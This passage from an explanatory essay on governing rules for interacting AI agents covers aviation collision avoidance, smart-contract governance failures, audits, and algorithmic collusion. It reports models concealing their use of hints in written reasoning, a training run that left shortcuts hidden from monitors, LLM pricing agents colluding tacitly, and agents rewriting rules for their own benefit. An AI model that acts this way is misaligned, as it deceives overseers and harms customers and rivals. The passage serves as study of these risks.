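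A shield covers only what its designers thought to limit. The landlord could keep the trained policy and add a rule that any van that has waited 60 minutes goes next. Because no van may hold the bay for more than 45 minutes, the furniture firm would then wait at most 105 minutes, provided that no other van was overdue. If three vans became overdue together, the last could wait 195 minutes. The firm could plan around these limits without anyone having to understand the network. However, the rule does not control which firms get the short waits. The landlord should also retrain the policy with the limit in place, since the network may otherwise leave furniture vans until the last permitted minute.

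### The output, the agents and the collective result

Predicting a rule's output means working out what it will require in a given state. A table lookup does this perfectly for ACAS X, but pilots still have to carry out the advisory. Version 7.0 of TCAS had an advisory worded "adjust vertical speed", which meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots moved in the wrong direction, even though the program had calculated a suitable manoeuvre and the advisory was in plain English. This happened 3.8 times per million flight hours in French airspace in 2004 and 2005, according to EUROCONTROL's safety study. Version 7.1 changed the wording to "level off".

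EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimates that this problem and the reversal fault together would have caused about one collision every three years in European airspace. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), TCAS 7.1 had a risk ratio of 1.59 per cent when both crews complied and 9.61 per cent when one didn't. One crew's noncompliance increased the risk by a factor of six, while replacing TCAS with ACAS X reduced it by a factor of about 2.4 in the more favourable of the two comparisons. A rule-setter with limited money for testing may learn more from watching how agents respond to a rule than from refining its output.

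Software agents respond without a pilot's delay, but not all in the same way. Violations in the POLIS experiment differed so much between language models that the landlord would need to test the rule with each firm's agent.

The collective result may be hard to predict even if every agent complies. Kumar and colleagues' evolved constitution scored similarly from run to run, but that is little evidence of how it would work in a mixed population of agents. In aviation, EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa more often moved an aircraft by over 300 feet, which could bring it close to a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL expected this to cause further advisories only rarely, because few encounters involve more than two aircraft.

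A successful rule can also change conditions so that they no longer match those in which it was tested. EUROCONTROL built its simulated encounters from radar records of 2015 and 2016, plus one day from 2018, and did not model future traffic. Yet FlightGlobal reports that one reason to adopt ACAS Xa is to let controllers space aircraft more closely, which would cause too many alerts with TCAS. If they do, aircraft will have encounters that were rare or absent in the tests, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service for that reason. The same could happen at the landlord's bay, where a trained policy that shortens the waits may attract vans that used to park elsewhere, creating queues that never formed in the simulations.

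## Running the rule as code and amending it

Even well-tested rules eventually run into conditions their makers did not expect, and somebody must then decide whether to follow, suspend or change them. Smart contracts are the longest trial of public, hand-written rules executed by software. People and trading bots have entrusted billions of dollars to these contracts since the blockchain Ethereum opened in 2015, and many of the failures were publicly visible.

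### How a smart contract works

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. On Ethereum and similar networks, the ledger holds programs as well as balances. A developer publishes a program, which gets its own address and can hold money. Anyone can then send it a signed message, called a transaction, and pay a small fee for the computation. Every computer runs the program on that message and records the same result. Operators called miners or validators, depending on the network, collect transactions into blocks and add them to the ledger in order.

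A contract for the loading bay might require each firm to deposit $500. A booking agent reserves 8:50, and a sensor at the barrier reports when the van arrives and leaves. Programmers call such a source of outside data an oracle. If the van stays 52 minutes, the contract moves $35 from the firm's deposit to the landlord, at $5 for each minute over 45. Nobody has to send an invoice, but the charge can't be waived, even for a driver who stopped to help an injured cyclist, unless the code includes a function for waivers. If the sensor misses the van's departure, the charge keeps rising.

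Supporters sum up this arrangement as "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who made the phrase famous in 1999, meant that software can constrain people as effectively as statutes do. Many users of smart contracts go further and claim that the code is the whole agreement, so the parties have consented to whatever it does and no court or committee should undo it. They value the predictability, since a firm that can read the code doesn't have to trust the landlord or guess what a judge would find reasonable.

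Courts have not accepted such a limit on their role. Hinkes (2021) concludes that, without significant legal reform, nothing in code or in a contract is likely to prevent a lawsuit over the outcome. Waivers and built-in dispute procedures can still make suing so unattractive that the code's outcome stands in most disputes. People can also defer to code to varying degrees. LexDAO (2022) proposed that organisations in Wyoming declare how far code governs them, with options ranging from allowing intervention only in emergencies to having an ordinary written agreement prevail over the code.

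### The DAO and its reversal

The DAO was an investment fund whose members would vote on projects while a smart contract held the money. Its disclaimer, which DAO Wiki reproduces, limited members' use of their tokens to the terms of the code. According to DuPont (2017), an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people paid in almost 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. That was about 14 per cent of all ether and was worth about $250 million.

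On 17 June an unknown person began to drain the fund through a flaw in how the code handled withdrawals. The makers had not intended this, but the code allowed it, and anyone could have found the flaw in the published code. A strict believer in "code is law" had no grounds for complaint, because on that view an intention not written into the code is not part of the agreement.

The other side proposed changing the ledger itself. Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*, but wrote that "no decision is the right one". At block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether from a list of accounts connected with The DAO to a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Programmers call such a change a hard fork, because computers that reject it end up with a different ledger. A vote among ether holders would determine the default setting in Geth,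 a widely used Ethereum program, but every operator could choose the other setting.

Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87 per cent support in the vote. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reported that the fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether, and that roughly 85 per cent of miners followed it. A minority kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, whose declaration of independence describes the blockchain as "absolute truth". According to Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Ethereum's foundation put its resources into the forked ledger but accepted that others might run the same code.

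Both camps therefore got the rule they wanted. The firms at a loading bay could not, because the street has only one bay. The reversal also depended on the size of the loss. Thousands of operators would hardly change their software over a flaw in a contract holding $5,000, so the victims would have to bear the loss.

### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

MakerDAO lends a currency called Dai, which is meant to stay worth one US dollar. A borrower locks ether in a vault and receives Dai worth less than the ether. If the price of ether falls too far, the code auctions the ether to recover the Dai. Bots called keepers bid against one another, and any ether left over goes back to the borrower.

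Suppose a borrower locks up ether worth $200 and takes 100 Dai. The price falls until the ether is worth $140, and an auction begins. Ignoring fees, competition should push a keeper to pay 100 Dai for about $100 worth of ether, which leaves the borrower $40 worth. But the code doesn't require that price, so if only one keeper bids, it can win all the ether for almost nothing. The borrower then loses the $40 worth they would have kept, and MakerDAO is left with a shortfall of about 100 Dai.

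This happened many times on 12 and 13 March 2020, when ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 collateral auctions from around 1,200 vaults. The rush of transactions congested the network and raised its fees. About four keepers were active. One had technical trouble, another ran out of Dai for several hours, and the other two bid close to zero, with many of those bids winning. MakerDAO found too little evidence to decide whether this was a planned attack.

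CoinDesk's opinion piece *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* cites a research team's estimate that 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations brought in nothing, at a cost of $8.3 million. MakerDAO bore most of that loss and put its own shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai. To cover the shortfall, the code created and sold new MKR, the token whose holders vote on MakerDAO's rules, which diluted the existing holders. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that borrowers lost up to $2.5 million more than they would have if the auctions had worked. MakerDAO did not compensate them, whether or not its token holders were liable.

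The code had not malfunctioned. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the liquidation mechanism worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress. A careful reader of the code could have seen that a lone bidder would win, but not that most keepers would drop out on the same night.

CoinDesk reports that MakerDAO had earlier cut the minimum time for bids in its code from three days to ten minutes. A keeper that needed several hours to find more Dai could no longer return in time to bid. But in a three-day auction, bidders bear the risk that the price of ether will fall while they wait for it. After the crash, token holders voted to change the auction settings to suit the network's capacity.

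### Compound's nine-day repair

Compound, another lending system, rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. In September 2021 they considered Proposal 62, which would set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. Several community members vetted it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. When it took effect on 29 September, an error let some users claim far more COMP than intended.

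Nobody could switch the rewards off immediately. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that any change had to go through a seven-day process, as reported in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. This included a review, a vote and a timelock, which is a compulsory wait between approval and effect. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, Compound used this process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to end the founding company's role as the main decision-maker.

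Within hours, a developer submitted a proposal to suspend the rewards. It passed, but it would have broken other companies' software that claimed rewards automatically, so the developer withdrew it on 6 October. A second proposal fixed the error without breaking that software and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared. Meanwhile, more COMP flowed into the faulty contract. Leshner had at first put the maximum loss at 280,000 tokens, but Tally, which publishes a newsletter on such votes, later counted about 480,000 at risk.

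According to the final tally in Compound's newsletter (2021), users had returned 163,000 tokens and left 130,000 unclaimed. About 200,000 were still missing, worth $60 million at roughly $300 each. Users' restraint limited the damage more than the amendment procedure did. A rule-setter shouldn't count on the same restraint from software agents, because an agent told to maximise its owner's income might not show it.

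The unanimous vote for Proposal 62 shows that approval is poor evidence that code is correct. Professional review isn't conclusive either. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *THEO hack* that a suspected attack in October 2026 created 19 million tokens of THEO, a project whose code had passed audits by three firms.

### Cronos rewinds its ledger

In August 2026, the validators of the Cronos blockchain reversed an attack within hours, using a much blunter method than the 2016 fork. According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), on 30 August an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral on Tectonic, a lending contract. About ten minutes later, the attacker borrowed $120.4 million against it.

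The Cronos team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes, and the validators halted the network. They then restored the ledger to the last block before the attack. This recovered about $111.2 million, but $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, where the validators had no control.

The restoration also erased everyone else's transactions from 10,961 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes. If an agent had bought goods during that period, it would have got its payment back even if the seller had already shipped them. Cronos was producing blocks again about 11 hours after the attack began. The 2016 fork came 33 days after the theft, but it moved ether only from listed accounts and left unrelated transactions alone.

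Cronos Network (2026) called the halt a "validator-consensus emergency action". The Cronos team admitted it had to weigh the stolen funds against finality, the expectation that nobody can reverse a recorded transaction. Users now know that finality on Cronos has an exception, but they don't know how large a loss must be before the validators invoke it.

### Ways to amend a rule

A rule-setter can choose in advance who may change a rule and how quickly. The main methods distribute predictability and power differently:

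| Method | What it gains | What it costs in predictability | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable code | Participants can study the rule once and rely on it | Known flaws remain until everyone moves to a new contract | Nobody, unless a majority alters the ledger |
| Upgradeable code | Quick repairs | Today's text may not apply tomorrow | Whoever controls upgrades |
| Time delay | Notice, and time to leave | Very little, but faults keep causing losses | Nobody new, since a delay restrains whoever makes changes |
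| Emergency stop | Smaller losses during an attack | A lawful action may fail without warning | The few people who can stop the system |
| Token vote | A decision by people with money at stake | The rule depends on the next vote | The largest holders, or anyone who can buy enough tokens |
| Entrenched higher rules | Limits that ordinary changes can't cross | Very little, though lower rules can still move within the limits | Every party with a veto over changing the limits |

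An upgradeable contract keeps its address but passes each message to a second contract that holds the current rules. Whoever controls the link between the two can substitute new rules. This power is dangerous because it is rarely limited to repairs, as an incident on the Ethereum-based network Arbitrum showed in April 2026. Thieves had taken $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and part of it was on Arbitrum.

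Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how a council froze 30,766 ether, worth $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). In a single step, the council replaced a core contract with a version that could act in the thief's name, moved the ether to a frozen address and restored the old contract. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* reports that nine of the 12 members voted in favour. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

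Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the freeze. Several also objected that no published criteria limited the power. The same technique would work on an honest user's account, and nine people could authorise it. The objectors asked the council to define which emergencies justify such an action, who may request one and what the council must disclose afterwards.

A narrower emergency power would let its holders pause a rule but not rewrite it, and the pause would end after a fixed time unless a wider vote extended it. Even a pause can do harm. Suspending Compound's rewards would have broken other companies' software, and suspending MakerDAO's auctions during the crash would have left its loans with less and less collateral. Whoever writes the power should therefore specify which rules apply during a pause. At the bay, an attendant might be able to switch off the booking system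 for one day, and vans would then unload in order of arrival.

In an invented case, a faulty rule loses $1 million a day, so a seven-day delay costs $7 million each time a fault needs repair. If that happens every two years, the delay costs an average of $3.5 million a year. It would still be worthwhile if it prevented, once every 28 years, a hostile change that would steal $100 million. Tally mentions a compromise in which urgent proposals face a shorter delay but need a larger majority.

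The security of a token vote depends on how much it costs to buy enough tokens to win. In September 2026, an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had stopped active development, and passed a vote that gave them control of contracts holding $9.5 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker escaped with $1.8 million before validators paused Neutron and then the connected Cosmos Hub. The Cosmos Hub stayed paused for about 24 hours, and its validators moved some of the attacker's tokens to a wallet that several of them controlled jointly. A long delay before such votes take effect would give owners time to withdraw their assets, provided that someone is still monitoring the votes.

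Entrenchment lets agents change some rules quickly while keeping others stable. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the example of agents that manage an office building. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment, as long as it logs the change. A higher rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C to protect occupants who take no part in the bargaining. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

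In Ghoroghi's example, the electricity grid's agent asks a building to use less power on a hot afternoon, and the building operator's agent proposes less cooling. A guard predicts that the temperature would reach 27.5°C, adds a safety margin of one degree, and rejects the plan because 28.5°C exceeds the ceiling. The operator's agent then proposes a smaller cut in cooling, with a predicted temperature of 26.9°C, and the guard accepts it 47 seconds after the original request. The accepted plan relaxes the ordinary temperature limit, which the rules allow, but stays within the ceiling, which the agents cannot change.

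A weak point in the example is that the safety margin comes from a model whose confidence the system re-estimates every week from its past errors. If the margin shrank from 1.0 to 0.4 degrees, the first plan would come to 27.9°C and satisfy the ceiling, even though nobody had changed the higher rule. Ghoroghi therefore wants the guard's model version and calibration dates logged and open to inspection, and warns that entrenchment is meaningless if someone can alter the enforcement software silently. The architecture is a proposal that nobody has tested on an occupied building.

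### Retraining a learned rule

When the landlord changes a written limit from 45 minutes to 40, everyone can see which stays are affected. Retraining a network may alter millions of weights at once and could change any decision, just as one new cost can alter entries throughout the ACAS X table. Even a network retrained with the same objective can rank the vans differently without anyone intending it, because of newer traffic data or a different random starting point.

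The participants may also not find out that the rule has changed. A change to a smart contract leaves a public record, but the landlord could replace the network overnight without the firms knowing why their vans wait longer. To be useful, a notice would need to include more than a statement that the allocation system has improved. It would need the date and version number, the reason for the change and the kinds of booking it affects.

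To write that notice, the landlord must compare the versions, for example by running recorded cases through both. Suppose the bay had 1,800 bookings last month and the two networks give different results for 90 of them. If the new network puts a furniture van further back in 70 of those cases, the landlord should say so, even if the average wait falls by a minute. But once the new network lets in a different van, the queue behind it changes and the next recorded case no longer fits. The landlord therefore needs simulation to compare whole mornings, and then a trial at the bay to see how the firms respond.

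The landlord could also give the firms a test copy of the next version a week before it takes effect. Nobody can read the rule, but the firms' agents could submit planned bookings to the copy and see how the new version would handle them. The agents could also use the copy to search for weaknesses, so the landlord might limit the number of trials per firm.

Distillation makes it much easier to give notice of a rule change, which depends more on whether people can read the rule than on whether they wrote it. In Koster and colleagues' formula for sharing a common pool, when the pool holds 180 units, the exponent of 22 gives about four units to a player who returned nothing. If a new search replaced 22 with 10, that player would get about 16. The rule-setter could announce the new exponent in one line, and every player could work out how it would affect them.

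To roll back a learned rule, the landlord needs the old weights, the code that prepares their inputs and the software that runs them. The landlord should also label each allocation with the version of the rule that produced it. If a policy keeps learning while in use, the landlord needs to save a copy of it regularly, because otherwise there is no earlier version to restore.

Restoring the files may take minutes, but the landlord can't reverse what has already changed on the street. Firms may have bought smaller vans to suit the new policy, and the old network may suit last year's traffic better than this year's. Similarly, Cronos could rewrite its own ledger but could not retrieve money that had left it. Rolling back is therefore easiest during a short trial, before participants have made expensive plans around the new version.

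### Institutions that revise their own rules

Some researchers want the agents to amend the rules themselves. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) contrast constitutions, "static charters fixed in advance", with institutions that continually interpret, enforce and revise their own norms. They argue that agents which each behave well can still cause harm together in ways no charter anticipates, and that people outside the system may react too slowly. They propose that agents detect unusual patterns, suggest changes to the norms and reduce the influence of peers that break them. They would assign rule-making, interpretation and the work itself to separate agents.

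MakerDAO's crash supports part of this argument, because a charter that nobody could amend would have kept the ten-minute auctions after everyone had seen them fail. But people amended that rule, and Bisconti and colleagues offer no experiment in which agents amended rules better than people do. Several of the same researchers later ran the Cournot experiment, where penalties greatly reduced market division. The agents in that experiment could not change the published list of offences, so the result supports enforcing a public rule but does not test letting agents revise the rules themselves.

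The main objection to letting agents revise their own rule is that firms get less notice of changes. A booking agent can read a new rule in a second, but its firm needs longer to decide whether to buy a smaller van or stop delivering sofas in the morning. If the agents revised the rule every hour, the firm could never rely on the version it had planned for. It would also have trouble finding out who had made a change and why.

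Agents may also revise rules in their own favour. If two firms' agents profit from dividing a market, they have a reason to relax the ban on doing so, and a group of agents could lower a rival's reputation until its objections no longer counted. Bisconti and colleagues recognise a related danger, that supervising models may share the biases of the agents they watch or collude with one another. They recommend varied sources of oversight and a clear separation of authority, and describe their architecture as an extension of human supervision.

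The landlord could allow quick revisions and still require notice. Each day, the agents might choose the bay's time limit from a range of 35 to 50 minutes and publish it by six in the morning. Any limit outside that range would need a week's notice and the landlord's signature. A furniture firm whose vans need 40 minutes could see from the range that the limit would be too short on some days, and ask for a higher minimum before the rule took effect.

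## Auditing the rule in operation

If the bay's time limit can change every morning, a firm billed for overstaying will want to know which limit applied that day. An auditor who looks into the complaint must establish which version of the rule was in force, what each agent saw and did, whether the agents followed the rule, and whether the rule caused the harm. Each of these depends on records that someone started keeping before anything went wrong.

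### What to record

| What the auditor must establish | Records for a written rule | Records for a learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was in force | The dated text and any code that applies it | The exact weights, the code that prepares their inputs, the software that runs them and any random seed |
| What each agent saw and did | Each agent's instructions, inputs, messages, actions and model version | The same, plus everything the rule itself took as input |
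| Whether the agents followed the rule | The facts that the text refers to, such as arrival times | Every decision the rule issued and what the agents did next |
| Whether the rule caused the harm | Enough data to replay the events under a different rule | The same, plus the objective and the results of tests before launch |

An auditor can rerun last Tuesday's allocations through the network only if the landlord saved every part of the system. If the landlord kept the weights but has since updated the program that turns camera images into arrival times, the rerun may give different results, and the auditor can't tell whether the update or an altered log caused the difference.

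The firms' agents are harder to rerun than the landlord's network. A language model's output is usually partly random, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that made Tuesday's booking. The auditor therefore relies on logs made at the time, which need to include the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. If an agent booked 9:30 instead of 8:50, the auditor can't tell from the output alone whether it misread the timetable or received a wrong one.

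In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing inputs matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a program look for the step where each run went wrong. The program found the step in 30 per cent of the runs when it had full records, but in only 17 per cent without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

### Why source code is not enough

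*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for an audit. It is insufficient because even experts may fail to work out from the code everything a program will do, and because publishing a file does not prove that the same file was running at the time being audited. A neural network's code reveals even less, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

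Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can establish some facts without it. Each morning, the landlord could publish a fingerprint of the network, a short string computed from its file. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the network from it. After a dispute, the auditor can receive the file in confidence and check that its fingerprint matches the published one.

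The landlord could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the furniture firm that Tuesday's allocation came from that network, without revealing the weights. For a large network, producing the proof takes far more computation than making the allocation, so the landlord might use one only for disputed allocations.

These tools can show that the landlord applied one rule to everybody, but a network that always sends furniture vans to the back of the queue would pass this check. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) similarly objects that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes. The auditor still has to measure outcomes, for example by comparing how long furniture and parcel vans waited.

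### Readable models and later explanations

An auditor who has the right file still can't understand the network in it. The landlord might offer an explanation, such as a rule distilled from the network or a list of the inputs that most affected a decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues against relying on such explanations. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model redundant. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell which.

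Suppose "shortest unloading time first" matches the network's decisions in 97 per cent of the bay's 1,800 monthly bookings. As an explanation of those decisions, it is wrong about the other 54. If the landlord adopts it as the rule in place of the network, a firm can prove that any departure from it is a violation.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, simple, readable models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Her best-known example is a model that uses three if–then rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone will be rearrested. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used.

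The condition about meaningful inputs matters because a network that recognises vans in camera images starts from millions of pixels, and no short list of rules does that job as well. In such cases, a later explanation may be the best available. Even where a readable rule works, it may perform less well than a network. Koster and colleagues found that their second planner earned players somewhat more than the formula did.

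Readability doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing its large mistakes.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can understand any algorithm through its purpose, design, inputs and results, even if they can't follow every calculation. The engineers of ACAS X found and corrected faults in a table that nobody could read, which supports his argument. But they had millions of simulated encounters to learn from, while the furniture firm has one complaint about one morning. Rules of interaction often depend on a few meaningful quantities, such as arrival times or units returned to a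 pool, so a rule-setter should at least try a readable model before settling for a network.

### Whether agents' stated reasons are true

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning as they work, so an auditor could read an agent's stated reasons for booking the 8:50 slot. This shortcut helps only if those reasons match what actually produced the action, a property researchers call faithfulness.

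A model's written reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gave models test questions with hints about the answer and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

Training can make the mismatch worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google gives this as an example of why it does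 not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If the landlord fined firms whenever their agents wrote about jumping the queue, the firms might end up with agents that jumped it without writing about it.

Written reasons can still affect what an agent does. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this with language models that set prices for two competing firms. In each round, every agent wrote plans and insights for the next round. The researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again.

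Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both tests, so the deletion alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

An auditor can treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If an agent wrote that it took the 8:50 slot because the cargo was fish, the auditor can rerun the agent many times with a cargo of books. If it books 8:50 just as often as it does with fish, the fish was probably not the reason.

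### Prices that nobody agreed on

A learned rule is the hardest kind to audit because it has no text or dated file. In the best-studied example, some pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being instructed to.

*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) made this concern prominent. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation and increasingly picks the best. Each program was trained only to maximize its own profit, yet after long training they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts that faded over several rounds, which made undercutting unattractive.

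Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the method in detail and concluded that the simulations did not give enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. Critics also doubted that firms would adopt a program that was slow and costly to train and easy for competitors to exploit.

Language models don't need that training. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. They could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion. One prompt emphasized long-run profit and included an instruction not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier exploration and included the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

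Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The prompt that stressed profit led to much higher prices, and the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Neither prompt looks like an order to fix prices, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Asking the model would not have revealed it either, since ChatGPT answered that it would not help a seller collude.

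The behavior has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price for a product that cost 1 to make was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Other experiments have tested when collusion breaks down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22 per cent with two agents that put a high value on future profit, but by only 11 per cent with four. When language models faced Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level. Mixing different language models may help less, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) presents evidence that this does not reliably disrupt collusion.

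A firm can also unintentionally strengthen its agents' tendency to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program revised the agents' prompts to increase profit. The agents then kept prices high more steadily, including in markets not used in the optimisation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even by an open model with only 7 billion parameters, and argues that firms should need certification before letting such agents make market decisions.

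### Measuring regret

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reduced market division with penalties, but an enforcer has to detect collusion before it can penalise anyone. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that testing a pricing program before deployment can show whether it will collude. Testers can try only a small portion of the market conditions the program will meet. A firm might also hide bad behaviour from them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

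They propose auditing the prices that the program actually charged. Under their definition, a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to its most profitable response to the market, including its rivals' current prices. The audit measures regret, the profit that the seller gave up by not pricing differently:

R = the largest average, over all rounds, of (s(p) − c) × x(s(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)

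Here p is the price the seller charged in a round, c is its cost per unit, and x is the number of units it would sell at a given price if its rivals' prices stayed the same. A substitution, such as "charge $52 whenever you charged $60", is written s. The auditor looks for the substitution that would have raised profit most.

In an example adapted from theirs, each unit costs shop A $10 and its rival, shop B, $20. Each of 1,000 customers values each shop's product at a random amount between $0 and $100. Each customer buys the product that is the better bargain, or nothing if both are priced above what they are worth to that customer.

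| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's sales | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $50 | $55 | 399 | $15,950 |
| Both collude | $60 | $66 | 342 | $17,110 |
| A undercuts while B stays put | $52 | $66 | 422 | $17,732 |

Colluding earns shop A $1,160 more than competing. But with B charging $66, A could have made another $622 by charging $52, so its regret is $622 per 1,000 customers. When both shops compete, A's regret is almost zero, because its price of $50 is very close to its best response to B's $55. A colluding shop passes up the extra $622 because it expects B to retaliate later. The formula ignores future retaliation, so a price that is profitable only because of that threat shows up as regret, whether or not there is evidence of an agreement.

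The auditor must consider substitutions for each price separately. Suppose A can recognise customers who value both products at no more than $50. A charges them $30, both shops charge everyone else $66, and ties go to A. A's profit is $17,803, slightly more than any single price would have brought, so it has no regret relative to the best single price. But if A had charged $52 whenever it charged $66, its profit would have been $19,732, so its regret is $1,929.

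To estimate sales at prices that A rarely charged, the auditor needs a log of each price, the resulting sales and the program's probability of choosing each possible price. If A charges $52 in 2 per cent of rounds, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by 50 to estimate what A would have sold at $52 across all rounds. The estimate then depends heavily on a small number of rounds, so it takes a lot of data to make it reliable.

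The original audit required sellers to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed that requirement. When data is missing, the refined audit assumes the highest regret that fits the records. For example, if A sold 442 units at $50 and never tried $52, the auditor assumes it could have sold 442 at $52, the most possible given that raising a price can't increase sales. A seller with sparse records may therefore fail the audit even if it competed.

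### What the regret audit misses

A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. A's collusive price of $60 would be the best response to B's $66 if A's unit cost were about $26. A regulator that doesn't know A's cost and treats anything from $5 to $30 as plausible would therefore accept A's price. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices passed once the range of accepted costs was wide enough. They recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the particular market.

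The audit also covers only what happened in one run, not the program in general. A seller could toss a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one, and would pass whenever it ran the competitive one.

Some sellers fail the test because their programs are bad at pricing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines programs that charge too much because they rely on a wrong model of demand. The test identifies such mistakes as well as learned collusion, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes as useful. Customers overpay either way, but a regulator who wants to punish collusion would need further evidence to tell the two apart.

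An audit of one seller at a time can miss harm that arises only because sellers' choices are correlated. Suppose the landlord auctions the 8:50 slot every day, and two agents each bid a random amount between $0 and $30. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The landlord receives $20 on average if the agents bid independently but $15 if they always bid the same amount, even though each agent's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases.

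In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no test of a single agent's bids can detect this kind of coordination, however much data the auditor has. They also argue that the regret audit can miss it, although part of that argument is a conjecture. The agents don't need to communicate, since two copies of the same language model may bid alike just from reading the same information.

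To test whether this happens, Xu and colleagues ran 20 language models under three prompts each. They removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the item for sale. The remaining parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 between copies of the same model and 0.0001 between different models, where 1 means they always move together. The effect is real but weak, and at the bay it would cost the landlord far less than $5 a slot.

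It would also be very hard to detect in a real market. In 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, ordinary pairs of bidders already bid so similarly that a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. The landlord could start by asking each firm which model its agent runs on.

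A regulator could also examine how pricing programs respond to each other. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) investigates whether a regulator could detect collusion from those responses without knowing the demand, a benchmark price or how the programs learned.

### Finding the agent and the step

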